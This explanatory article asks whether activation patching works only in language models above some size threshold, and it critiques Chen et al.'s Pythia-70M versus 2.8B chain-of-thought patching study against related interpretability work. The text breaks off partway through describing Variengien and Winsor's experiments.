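# Does activation patching only work in language models above a certain size?

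## What activation patching does and what it means for it to work

Activation patching is a technique for finding out what a neural network's internal states do. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves part of its internal state, and puts that state into a second run on a different input. If the second run's output changes, the copied state has a causal effect on the output. Researchers also call the technique causal tracing or interchange intervention. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

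Much of this research uses small language models because they need less computing power. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, reported that patching had an effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but no reliable effect in a 70-million-parameter model, and called this a "clear scale threshold". Whether activation patching has such a threshold depends a good deal on what researchers copy, how they score the result, and what they mean by a patch working.

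### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

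Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A head at one position can use information only from that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model that has learned where the tower is gives "Paris" the highest logit.

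Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model produces its answer at the final token, "in", so information about the landmark has to travel there from the earlier token "Tower". A patch at "Tower" in a layer after that transfer comes too late to change the answer.

### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard experiment as three runs of the same model:

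1. The clean run. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations, the internal values it computes along the way.
2. The corrupted run. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. The patched run. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the one from the clean run.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model, the source run, into another, the target run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of a Colosseum prompt changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied activation was therefore enough, in that context, to change the answer to "Paris". One such result is little evidence by itself, so researchers repeat the patch over many layers, positions and prompt pairs and plot the effects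 as a map.

The method only detects the effects of differences between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so patching will not reveal the parts of the model that handle English or sentences about places, because they behave much the same in both runs.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two attention heads each carry the landmark's identity and either one is enough to produce the answer. Restoring one head brings "Paris" back, but corrupting one head changes nothing, so a researcher who only tried corrupting them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

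Studies also differ in how they corrupt the prompt. Some swap the landmark for another one, and others add random noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Noise produced a peak in the MLP effects around layer 16 that was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. They recommend swapping, because noise can put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. A difference this large from the corruption method alone is a serious problem for anyone comparing a small model in one paper with a large model in another.

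### Scoring the result

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers then rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If a model has a logit difference of 4.0 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run, the score is (1.0 + 3.5) / (4.0 + 3.5) = 4.5 / 7.5 = 0.6, so the patch closes 60% of the gap. "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run, "Rome" is about 33 times as likely as "Paris" in the corrupted run, and "Paris" is 2.7 times as likely as "Rome" in the patched run.

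A score of 0.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patch can score about 0.47 just by damaging the computation. If the damage gives both cities the same logit, the difference is 0 and the score is 3.5 / 7.5, even though no information about Paris has reached the target run. Checking that the logit of "Paris" rose, and rose more than that of a third city, helps rule this out. The score also becomes unstable when the model cannot do the task, because the clean and corrupted values are then nearly equal and the denominator is close to zero.

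The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched Pythia-410m on a task about the sentiment of film reviews. Copying the whole state at the adjective and the verb gave about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input, so a run that mixes two prompts can produce a more extreme output than either prompt does alone.

Some papers report the probability of the correct answer instead. Probability is easier to picture, but the same change in logit difference can shift it by different amounts, depending on the starting point. Counting only the two cities, raising the logit difference by 2 lifts "Paris" from 3% to 18% if the difference starts at −3.5, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1. Another option is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean one. Zhang and Nanda recommend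 the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer that the copied activation should produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a run as a success when the source answer outscores the target's own. They note that this applies a cut-off to the same quantity that the logit difference measures. In the example above, the cut-off is 0.47, so a patch that scores 0.6 counts as a success and one that scores 0.4 counts as a failure.

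IIA can therefore rise suddenly with model size even when the continuous score rises gradually, which complicates claims about thresholds. Suppose four models of increasing size have the same clean and corrupted values as before, and their patches score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on every prompt pair. The continuous score rises in even steps, while IIA jumps from 0% to 100% between the second model and the third. Real prompt pairs vary, which smooths the jump, but the rise in IIA can still be sudden.

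Filtering prompts by whether the model answers them correctly can also mean that two models of different ability are scored on different sets of prompts. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) scores each patch by whether it flips the model's answer, and keeps only the prompt pairs that the model answered correctly before patching. This filter left 90–98% of the pairs on two easy tasks but 57–77% on a harder one, in which the model must continue with a larger number.

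### What a researcher can copy

The coarsest patch copies the full residual-stream vector at one layer and one or more positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every position of one layer reproduces the source run's answer exactly, provided that the two prompts have the same length and the later layers depend only on that layer's output. The score is then 1 in a model of any size, so this form of activation patching has no size threshold. A dispute about size can only concern patches that copy less than a whole layer.

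A finer patch copies the output of a single component, such as one attention head. Researchers use these patches to find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task.

Concepts may not correspond to individual components, so a third kind of patch copies only a subspace of a state, which is its coordinates along one or a few chosen directions. The target state t becomes t + PPᵀ(s − t), where s is the source state and the columns of P are the chosen directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. Researchers commonly choose these directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them until the patched model gives the answers the researcher expects.

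Patching a learned subspace often moves the output more than patching the whole state does, and a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows how that can happen. The two prompts differ by one unit along the first coordinate only, and the output increases equally with both coordinates. Copying the whole state moves the output by 1. Copying only the direction halfway between the first coordinate and the diagonal moves it by about 1.21, because the patch also shifts the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the prompts don't differ. If the output depends on the second coordinate alone, the whole-state patch does nothing, but copying the direction halfway between the two coordinates moves the output by half a unit. In their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding a larger one, so a strong DAS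 score partly reflects how the directions were trained.

The fourth kind of patch uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature strengths. SAEs are used because a model seems to store more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap (superposition), and an SAE with many more features than the vectors have dimensions may separate them. Chen and colleagues encode the source and target states, overwrite a chosen set of the target's features with the source's values, decode the result and run the model's remaining layers on it.

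An SAE patch can fail because of the SAE. Its reconstruction is never exact, so the decoded state differs somewhat from the original before anyone changes a feature. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that SAE reconstructions, DAS patches and shifts along a mean difference all drift away from the states a model naturally produces. They add that this drift is sometimes harmless. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how well various methods locate a concept inside a state. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the state.

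Steering resembles all of these, but it uses the same vector for every prompt, whereas a patch brings in the state from one particular source run. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as choosing a concept, computing a vector for it and adding that vector to the model's activations. One way to compute the vector is to subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The terms are used loosely, and *Steering off Course* (2025) treats vectors that summarise a whole task as a form of activation patching.

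*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering with patching in one Qwen and one Llama model, on one task each. The reference was the effect of a patch that copies the correct prompt's final-token state at one layer and every layer after it. Copying the state at the one layer alone gave less than 2% of that effect. Steering at the same layer gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but only with vectors 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical natural difference between the runs. Steering can thus succeed where a patch at the same layer fails, and a finding about how steering changes with model size does not carry over to patching.

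### Four meanings of "works"

The weakest claim is that patching changes the model's output. Almost any large disturbance will do that, so the claim needs a control, such as a patch with randomly chosen features.

A stronger claim is that the effect is localised, meaning that patches matter at a few places and hardly anywhere else. Mueller and colleagues test proposed circuits by patching everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. The places where patches matter can change with the method of corruption even when the model stays the same, as the comparison of noise with swapped names showed.

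One can also claim that the copied content determines the answer. If so, a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower should produce "Paris", and one from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate should produce "Berlin". In a demanding test of this kind, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the internal record of the current state without changing the visible text. In Qwen, the next step followed from the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. They also inserted a real state from another run, chosen so that its own next step conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time on the first version, so the patch supplied a state to compute with rather than a ready-made answer.

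The most specific claim is that a named feature accounts for the effect, for example that a particular direction or SAE feature represents the city a landmark is in. For this claim to hold, the label must be right, the feature must have a larger effect than random features, and that effect must not be an artifact of the search that found the feature.

A size threshold for one of these claims may not apply to the others. A small model might spread the identity of a landmark over many overlapping directions. Copying its whole state would then transfer the city, but copying only a few features would not. Chen and colleagues patched SAE features and measured the rise in the correct answer's probability, so a null result in their smaller model does not rule out that a whole-state patch would succeed there.

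### What changes when a model gets bigger

A model with more parameters usually has wider vectors, more layers and more attention heads, and it can usually do more tasks. Any of these differences might change a patch's effect. Models from different developers also differ in training data and design, so researchers look for a size series, which is a set of models from one family that differ mainly in parameter count.

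The Pythia models are the best-known series built for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 snapshots of each model taken during training.

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 |
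| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |

Much of the smallest model consists of embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these out when measuring size. By that count, the 2.8B model is about 133 times as large as the 70M model, rather than the 40 times their names suggest. It also has more than five times as many layers and five times the width, so comparing these two models cannot show whether a difference comes from the layers or the width. Models in the middle of the series are more useful for separating the two. The 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M model but vectors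 twice as wide, and the 1.4B model has the same width as the 1.0B model but 1.5 times as many layers.

Ability is harder to separate from size within the Pythia family, because all the models were trained on the same text and the larger ones generally learned more from it. The two are easier to separate when comparing models from different families. Mueller and colleagues gave four models simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, got 6% right, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, about four times as large, got all of them right. On indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, GPT-2 small scored 92% and Llama-3.1 8B only 71%.

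## The case for a size threshold

The most direct evidence for a size threshold is a comparison of two Pythia models by Chen and colleagues. They were studying chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question, for example by adding "Let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to the prompt. Such prompts often produce better answers, but the steps a model writes may not be the ones that led to its answer. Chen and colleagues looked for signs that the prompt changes the model's internal computation as well as its text. They found such signs mainly in the larger model and attributed the difference to size.

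### The experiment

The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths word problems with numerical answers. Each model received each problem in a bare prompt, which contained only the problem, and in a chain-of-thought prompt, which put three worked examples before it. The examples were the same for every problem. Chen and colleagues recorded the residual-stream vector in layer 2 of each model, at the last token of the prompt.

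They then trained separate SAEs on these vectors for each model and each type of prompt. They used two dictionary sizes, which they describe as ratios of 4 and 8. If the ratio is the number of features per dimension of the vector, as is usual, the dictionaries had 2,048 and 4,096 features for Pythia-70M, and 10,240 and 20,480 for Pythia-2.8B.

Chen and colleagues copied the strengths of K features from the chain-of-thought run into the bare run on the same problem, and also patched in the opposite direction. Top-K patches used the features whose strengths differed most between the two runs. Random-K patches, the control, used K features chosen at random. They tested up to 1,000 problems per condition, with K between 1 and 256 in the published version.

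The score was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P(correct answer, patched) − log P(correct answer, before patching)

With natural logarithms, a gain of 1 makes the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely, and a gain of 3.2 makes it about 25 times as likely. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Chen (2025) first considered scoring how close the model's number came to the right one, but dropped the idea because a closer number doesn't mean better reasoning.

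### What happened in the two models

The appendix to the preprint gives approximate values for the Top-K patches:

| Model and dictionary ratio | Chain-of-thought features into the bare run | Bare features into the chain-of-thought run |
|---|---|---|
| 70M, ratio 4 | No gain, then a fall to about −8 | A slightly less steep fall |
| 70M, ratio 8 | Below zero throughout, lowest about −3 | About +3 at K=2, about +1 by K=128 |
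| 2.8B, ratio 4 | Over +2.5 at K=2, later about +1.8 | Roughly flat |
| 2.8B, ratio 8 | Over +3.2 at K=2, later about +2.4 | A gradual rise |

In Pythia-2.8B, two features were enough for most of the benefit, and adding more reduced it slightly. In Pythia-70M, the same operation never helped, and at worst it made the correct answer roughly 3,000 times less likely. When Chen and colleagues fixed K at 20 and looked at individual problems, the large model's changes were mostly positive, while the small model's were spread almost evenly around zero, with some as large as 30 in either direction. If the curves show averages, a fall of 30 on one problem in ten would be enough to lower the curve by 3.

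Chen and colleagues found that patching changed the output of both models. The effects were large in the small model, Pythia-70M, and they report p < 0.001 for all of the patching effects, including declines. But contrary to expectation, features from a chain-of-thought prompt did not reliably make the correct answer more likely in Pythia-70M. Their abstract summarises this result as "no reliable effect", which is easy to misread as meaning that patching did nothing.

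The reverse patches fit Chen and colleagues' account poorly. With the larger dictionary, copying features from the bare run into the chain-of-thought run raised the correct answer's log-probability in Pythia-70M by about 3. This is nearly as large as the best gain in Pythia-2.8B, and the features came from a prompt with no worked examples. They interpret the result as a "fragile advantage" of the chain-of-thought setting, but by their own score, features from the bare prompt helped. They also describe the reverse curve in Pythia-2.8B as rising and conclude that the patch erodes performance, although a rise on this score is an improvement. A gain of about 3 can evidently occur in this setup for reasons unrelated to chain-of-thought reasoning.

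A separate test measured how easy the features were to describe. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict where the feature would be active. The explanation score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity. In Pythia-2.8B, the average score was 0.056 for features from the chain-of-thought prompt and −0.013 for features from the bare prompt (p = 0.004). In Pythia-70M, the averages were 0.018 for chain-of-thought and 0.016 for bare (p = 0.935).

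A perfect description would score 1, so even the best of these averages indicates almost no relationship. A significant result in one model and a non-significant result in the other also don't establish that the two models differ. The published averages and standard deviations, with 50 features per condition, are enough to test directly whether the prompt made a bigger difference in the larger model. That test gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline.

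### From "threshold" to "contrast"

Chen and colleagues attribute the results to model capacity. The chain-of-thought prompt left more of the activations close to zero in both models, especially in Pythia-2.8B. They argue that the larger model responds to the prompt by organising its features more selectively, with useful information spread over many moderately active ones. The smaller model, in their view, has too little capacity to form new internal structure, so its features have nothing useful to transfer. They call this "a broader, capacity-dependent phenomenon".

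The phrase "clear scale threshold" comes from the abstract of the July 2025 preprint. In the version published by the AAAI conference in 2026, Chen and colleagues replaced it with "a clear contrast for these two scales". They also changed "sufficiently large models" to "the larger model" in the discussion, and "larger models" to "the larger Pythia model" in the conclusion. They kept one general claim in the list of contributions, that chain-of-thought prompting improves the faithfulness of reasoning "but only in sufficiently large models".

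The data can support only the narrower wording. Chen and colleagues tested none of the four Pythia models that lie between these two in size, so their results fit either a sudden jump anywhere in the gap or a steady improvement across it.

### The same layer number at different depths

Layer 2 is a third of the way through Pythia-70M, which has six layers, but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B, which has 32. In the AAAI version, Chen and colleagues justify choosing layer 2 by citing earlier research that found SAE features in early layers easier to interpret. This is a good reason to expect readable features at layer 2, but not to expect that features there matter for solving maths problems or that layer 2 does the same job in both models.

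The difference in depth alone could produce at least part of the contrast. The patch replaces only the state at the last token, so later layers can still bring in information about the problem from earlier tokens. Pythia-2.8B has about 30 layers left to do this and recover from any damage, while Pythia-70M has about four. A poor replacement state would therefore do more harm in the smaller model even if both models represented the worked examples equally well. The same relative depth in Pythia-2.8B would be around layer 11. Chen accepts in the thesis that a layer-by-layer analysis would be necessary to see the full influence of the prompt.

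K has a similar problem. At the lower dictionary ratio, 128 features are about 6% of Pythia-70M's dictionary and about 1% of the larger model's. Each increase in K therefore replaces five times as large a share of the dictionary in Pythia-70M, which may be one reason its curve keeps falling as K grows.

The quality of the SAEs could matter too. Chen and colleagues trained them separately for each model and do not report how accurately the SAEs reconstruct the activations. If the SAEs for Pythia-70M were less accurate, its patches would do more damage, but this would have little to do with how the model handles worked examples.

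### What the patch copied

Chen and colleagues recorded the chain-of-thought features in this experiment at the end of a prompt containing three solved examples and one unsolved problem. The model had not yet written any reasoning about the problem, so the features do not come from a chain of thought, despite their name. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) instead copied states from a model's generated reasoning into a run where the model answered the same question directly, and measured whether the final answer was correct.

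The worked examples also give a model information unrelated to reasoning, mainly that an answer should come next and what it should look like. A patch that copied only this information could raise the score. Suppose the chance that a number comes next is 1% after the bare prompt, and the patch raises it to 25% without changing the numbers' relative probabilities. Every number, right or wrong, then becomes 25 times as likely, and the log-probability of a one-token correct answer rises by 3.2, which is the gain Chen and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B.

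The experiments score only the correct answer, so their results cannot show whether the patch helps with the problem itself or transfers only the answer format. Scoring a wrong number of the same length would help separate the two explanations. Another test would be to patch in the state from a different maths problem, which should work just as well if the patch transfers only the format.

The Top-K ranking may make this worse, since it favours whatever differs most between the two prompts. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) challenges the common practice of identifying "reasoning features" by comparing their activity on reasoning text and other text. Reasoning text has its own vocabulary ("first", "therefore", "the answer is"), and an SAE feature that is more active on it may be tracking those words.

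### Whether the prompts fitted

Both prompt types were limited to 256 tokens. The chain-of-thought prompt had to fit three example questions, three detailed solutions and the current problem into this space, an average of about 37 tokens for each of the seven parts. That is very little for a detailed solution to a word problem. Chen and colleagues state that they avoided truncation by tokenizing the full problem, "subject only to a maximum input length", but a maximum length is what causes truncation. They do not report how long the prompts were.

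The lost text would depend on which end the software cut. The experiment used the Hugging Face library, which cuts from the end by default. The worked examples come first and are the same for every problem, so cutting far enough from the end would remove the current problem entirely and make the source state identical for all 1,000 problems. The experiment would then be more like steering, which adds the same vector every time, than patching. Cutting from the beginning would instead remove some of the worked examples.

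Truncation alone could not create a difference between the two models, since they use the same tokenizer and would have received the same shortened prompts. But if truncation left the source state with no information about the current problem, the gain in Pythia-2.8B could not be evidence that information about how to solve that problem had transferred.

### Whether the features matched

Copying feature 17 from one run to another only makes sense if feature 17 means the same thing in both. Chen describes the patch as replacing values at the same positions in the list of features, but each prompt type had its own separately trained SAE. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 17 in one would normally have no connection with feature 17 in the other. Neither the thesis nor the paper describes a step that matches them. Starting both SAEs from the same random values might have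 kept some features aligned, but neither text mentions doing this.

Chen may have avoided the problem by encoding both runs with one SAE, since the formulas refer to "the SAE encoder" in the singular. The features would then match, but the SAE would have been trained on only one of the two prompt types. It would probably reconstruct activations from the other type less accurately, and it might lack features for some of what they represent. Neither the thesis nor the paper specifies which SAE Chen used for the patches.

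If the dictionaries did not match, the patch would write unrelated numbers into the target state. Ranking features by how much their strengths differ would be meaningless, so the top-ranked features would have no particular advantage over random ones.

### Why random features did better

In Pythia-2.8B, patching random features often worked better than patching top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an improvement in the model's confidence "from 1.2 to 4.3". They give no unit, but a log-probability cannot be positive, so these figures are presumably the gains from the two kinds of patch. They attribute the result to useful information being spread over many moderately active features, which the ranking misses and random selection sometimes includes.

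The gain from copying top-ranked features was highest at K=2 and declined as K increased, which fits this explanation poorly. If the information were spread over many features, copying two should do little and copying more should do progressively better.

Chen and colleagues state in the methods that they drew the random features from the full dictionary, but in the results they describe these features as "CoT-activated". Suppose that 200 of the 10,240 features in the smaller dictionary for Pythia-2.8B differ between the two runs. Two features drawn at random from the full dictionary would miss all 200 about 96% of the time, and overwriting them would then change nothing. Drawing from CoT-activated features would make a change more likely.

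The SAE's reconstruction error can alter the output even when a patch changes no features. The score compares the patched run with the model "before patching". If that means the model with its original activation, every score includes the effect of this error, even when the copied features contribute nothing. Encoding and decoding the bare run's state without changing any features would measure the effect, but Chen and colleagues report no such test. This effect would also explain why the score jumps at K=2 and then hardly grows.

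The reverse patches are some evidence against this explanation. In Pythia-2.8B at the lower dictionary ratio, copying features into the chain-of-thought run had almost no effect, so reconstruction would have to help after a bare prompt but not after worked examples. That could happen if, for instance, the examples had already led the model to expect an answer, leaving less room for improvement. Still, the difference between the two directions is the study's best evidence that the chain-of-thought prompt contributes something. Because random features also did well, the difference doesn't show that the contribution comes from any particular features.

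### Whether the models could solve the problems

A prompt can improve a model's reasoning only if the model can make some use of it. As evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps on GSM8K, Chen and colleagues cite results from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM is about 190 times as large as Pythia-2.8B, and its results don't establish that the prompting helps either Pythia model. The patching experiment depends on whether it does, but Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for either Pythia model, with or without worked examples.

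Pythia-70M's extreme scores suggest that it initially rated some correct answers as very unlikely. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so a gain of 30 is only possible if the correct answer started at −30 or lower. Guessing randomly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give about −11 per token. If those answers were one or two tokens long, the model rated them less likely than random guessing would. A longer answer would make the figure less striking, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many tokens they scored.

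The larger model's 25-fold gain is also hard to interpret without the starting probability. A rise from 2% to 50% would be impressive, but after a rise from one in a million to one in 40,000, the model would still almost never give the correct answer. So the smaller model may have been unable to do the problems, and the larger one either barely able or also unable. Any size threshold in the results could then be a threshold for doing word problems rather than for patching.

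### Binding in larger Pythia and LLaMA models

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) provides stronger support for an effect of size. It studies how a model keeps track of which facts belong together. For example, a text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To correctly answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives, the model has to connect, or bind, Bob to Thailand and Alice to France.

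They propose that the model gives each pair an internal label, which they call a binding ID. The state at "France" would contain information about France together with the label of the first pair, and the state at "Alice" would contain the same pair's label. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose label matches hers. In its simplest form, the idea is that the two parts add up:

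state at a country = vector for the country + vector for the pair's label

Feng and Steinhardt first tested this with ordinary activation patching in Meta's LLaMA-30B. They replaced the activations at a country's name, in all layers at once, with those from a different text. The model then associated the new country with the person in the original text, as the proposal predicts. When they made the model treat two names or two countries as if they had swapped places, its answers hardly changed, so it was not relying on position alone.

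They then changed the labels without changing the countries. To isolate the difference between the labels, they subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, which should cancel out the effects of the particular countries. They added this average difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

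It did so almost every time, and the share of answers that followed the original text fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping the labels of the people had the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels should cancel out, and it brought accuracy back to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had practically no effect, so general damage to the model cannot explain the result. Chen and colleagues' experiment has no comparable test, because their score does not measure whether a patch leads to a particular new answer.

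The label vectors also worked outside the task that produced them. Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, and replaced the labels with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes and 80% with labels from a task about fruits, but only 47% with labels from short biographies. Random labels gave 31%. In LLaMA-13B, they also found that combinations of label vectors often worked as labels, and that the model confused pairs whose labels were too close together.

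To study size, they repeated the label swap with three pairs across the Pythia and LLaMA series, leaving out LLaMA-65B because it required too much compute. The swap worked better in larger models. They report binding IDs in "every sufficiently large model" from both families and conclude that only the larger models had them. Results for individual models appear only in a chart, and the text does not list which sizes failed.

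"Sufficiently large" is a weak threshold unless the required size is fixed in advance, because otherwise any model without the mechanism can count as too small, and no model can contradict the claim. The swap also became more effective as model size increased, which sounds like a gradual improvement. Feng and Steinhardt measured its effect by accuracy, a metric that, like IIA, can make a smooth change look abrupt.

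The size comparison has two further limits as evidence about patching. First, a model that can't answer questions about three people and three countries has no working labels to swap, so a failed swap in that model is weak evidence about the method. Feng and Steinhardt measured each model's accuracy without any intervention, which makes it possible to check for this. Second, the label swap adds an average vector to the activations, which makes it closer to steering than to copying a state from another run. They carried out the ordinary patches on LLaMA-30B, so the evidence on size comes from a different kind of intervention.

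A small model might also solve the task in another way. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reported that nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combine three mechanisms to recall which items belong together. One relies on position and works well for items near the beginning or end of the text but poorly for those in the middle. The smallest model is nearly as large as Pythia-2.8B, so the study does not cover the sizes where a threshold between Chen and colleagues' two models would lie. A failed label swap in a smaller model rules out one proposed mechanism there, but a patch designed around another mechanism could still succeed.

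### Attention heads across GPT-2 sizes

Research on an older family of models gives less support to a threshold. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) examines gender bias in GPT-2 models of several sizes, using sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to people with different occupations. It measures each attention head's indirect effect, the part of a change in the output that passes through that head. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers of each model. Mostly the same heads had large effects across variations of the dataset, which would be unlikely if the effects were noise. The study also included a version of GPT-2 small with random weights for comparison.

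These results include GPT-2 small, which is much closer in size to Pythia-70M than to Pythia-2.8B. Every model has a strongest head, even if its effect is weak, so the location of the strongest heads doesn't show how strong they are. The pattern is therefore compatible with effects that grow with size, but it doesn't show that the method fails at any particular size.

The pattern also bears on Chen and colleagues' choice of layer. If the most influential parts of a model tend to lie at a similar relative depth, comparisons between models of different sizes should patch at the same relative depth, not the same layer number. Gender bias and maths problems may depend on different layers, but layer 2 is close to the middle of Pythia-70M, while the middle of Pythia-2.8B is layer 16.

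## The case that small models can be patched

Researchers developed much of activation patching on small models. One of its best-known results comes from GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Pythia-2.8B. If patching only worked in models with billions of parameters, that result would be wrong, and so would many later ones. On this view there is no general threshold, and the open question is which tasks and kinds of patch fail in small models.

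### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the model by logit difference and made corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three different ones.

They patched attention heads, starting with those that act directly on the answer and working back to the heads that feed them. Of the model's 144 heads, they assigned 26 to the circuit. The main types work in sequence:

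- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and so register that this name has occurred before. Induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text, supply similar information by a longer route.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend from the last token to the names and copy the one they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, that is "Mary".

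Patching gave evidence for the links between these steps as well as for the list of heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John". When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept most of its preference for the right name. They also found backup heads, which take over the copying if a researcher disables the main name movers. The effects in this 12-layer model were localised and concerned specific information.

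In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this circuit in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They added three tasks: choosing a pronoun for a named person, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Patching every connection at every training snapshot would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the other activations with those from a corrupted prompt.

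Similar algorithms and types of heads tended to recur across model sizes, and larger models had larger circuits. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared, had a different effect from the one Wang and colleagues found. They work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but they help in Pythia because they mainly lower the score of the repeated name.

The training snapshots are an argument against a parameter threshold. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the model learned the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from earlier snapshots are generally not meaningful, because the model performs poorly at that stage. A Pythia model therefore develops a meaningful circuit during training while its parameter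 count stays the same.

Their evidence is weakest for the smallest model. Pythia-70M performed worst and tended to finish training below the level the others reached. The circuits were also found using estimated patches, though each finished circuit was tested with real ones.

### Copying a whole state

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) covers the widest range of sizes, with patching experiments on 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families that have 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The models have to find something in a text. A typical prompt contains a short story about an architect called Michael in Cusco, followed by a question about the city or the character's name or job.

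They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token, one layer at a time, between prompts with different stories and different questions. Suppose the source prompt asks for the city in its story, and the target prompt asks for the character's name in another story. The patched model can then do one of three things:

- It gives the name in the target story, so the patch changed nothing.
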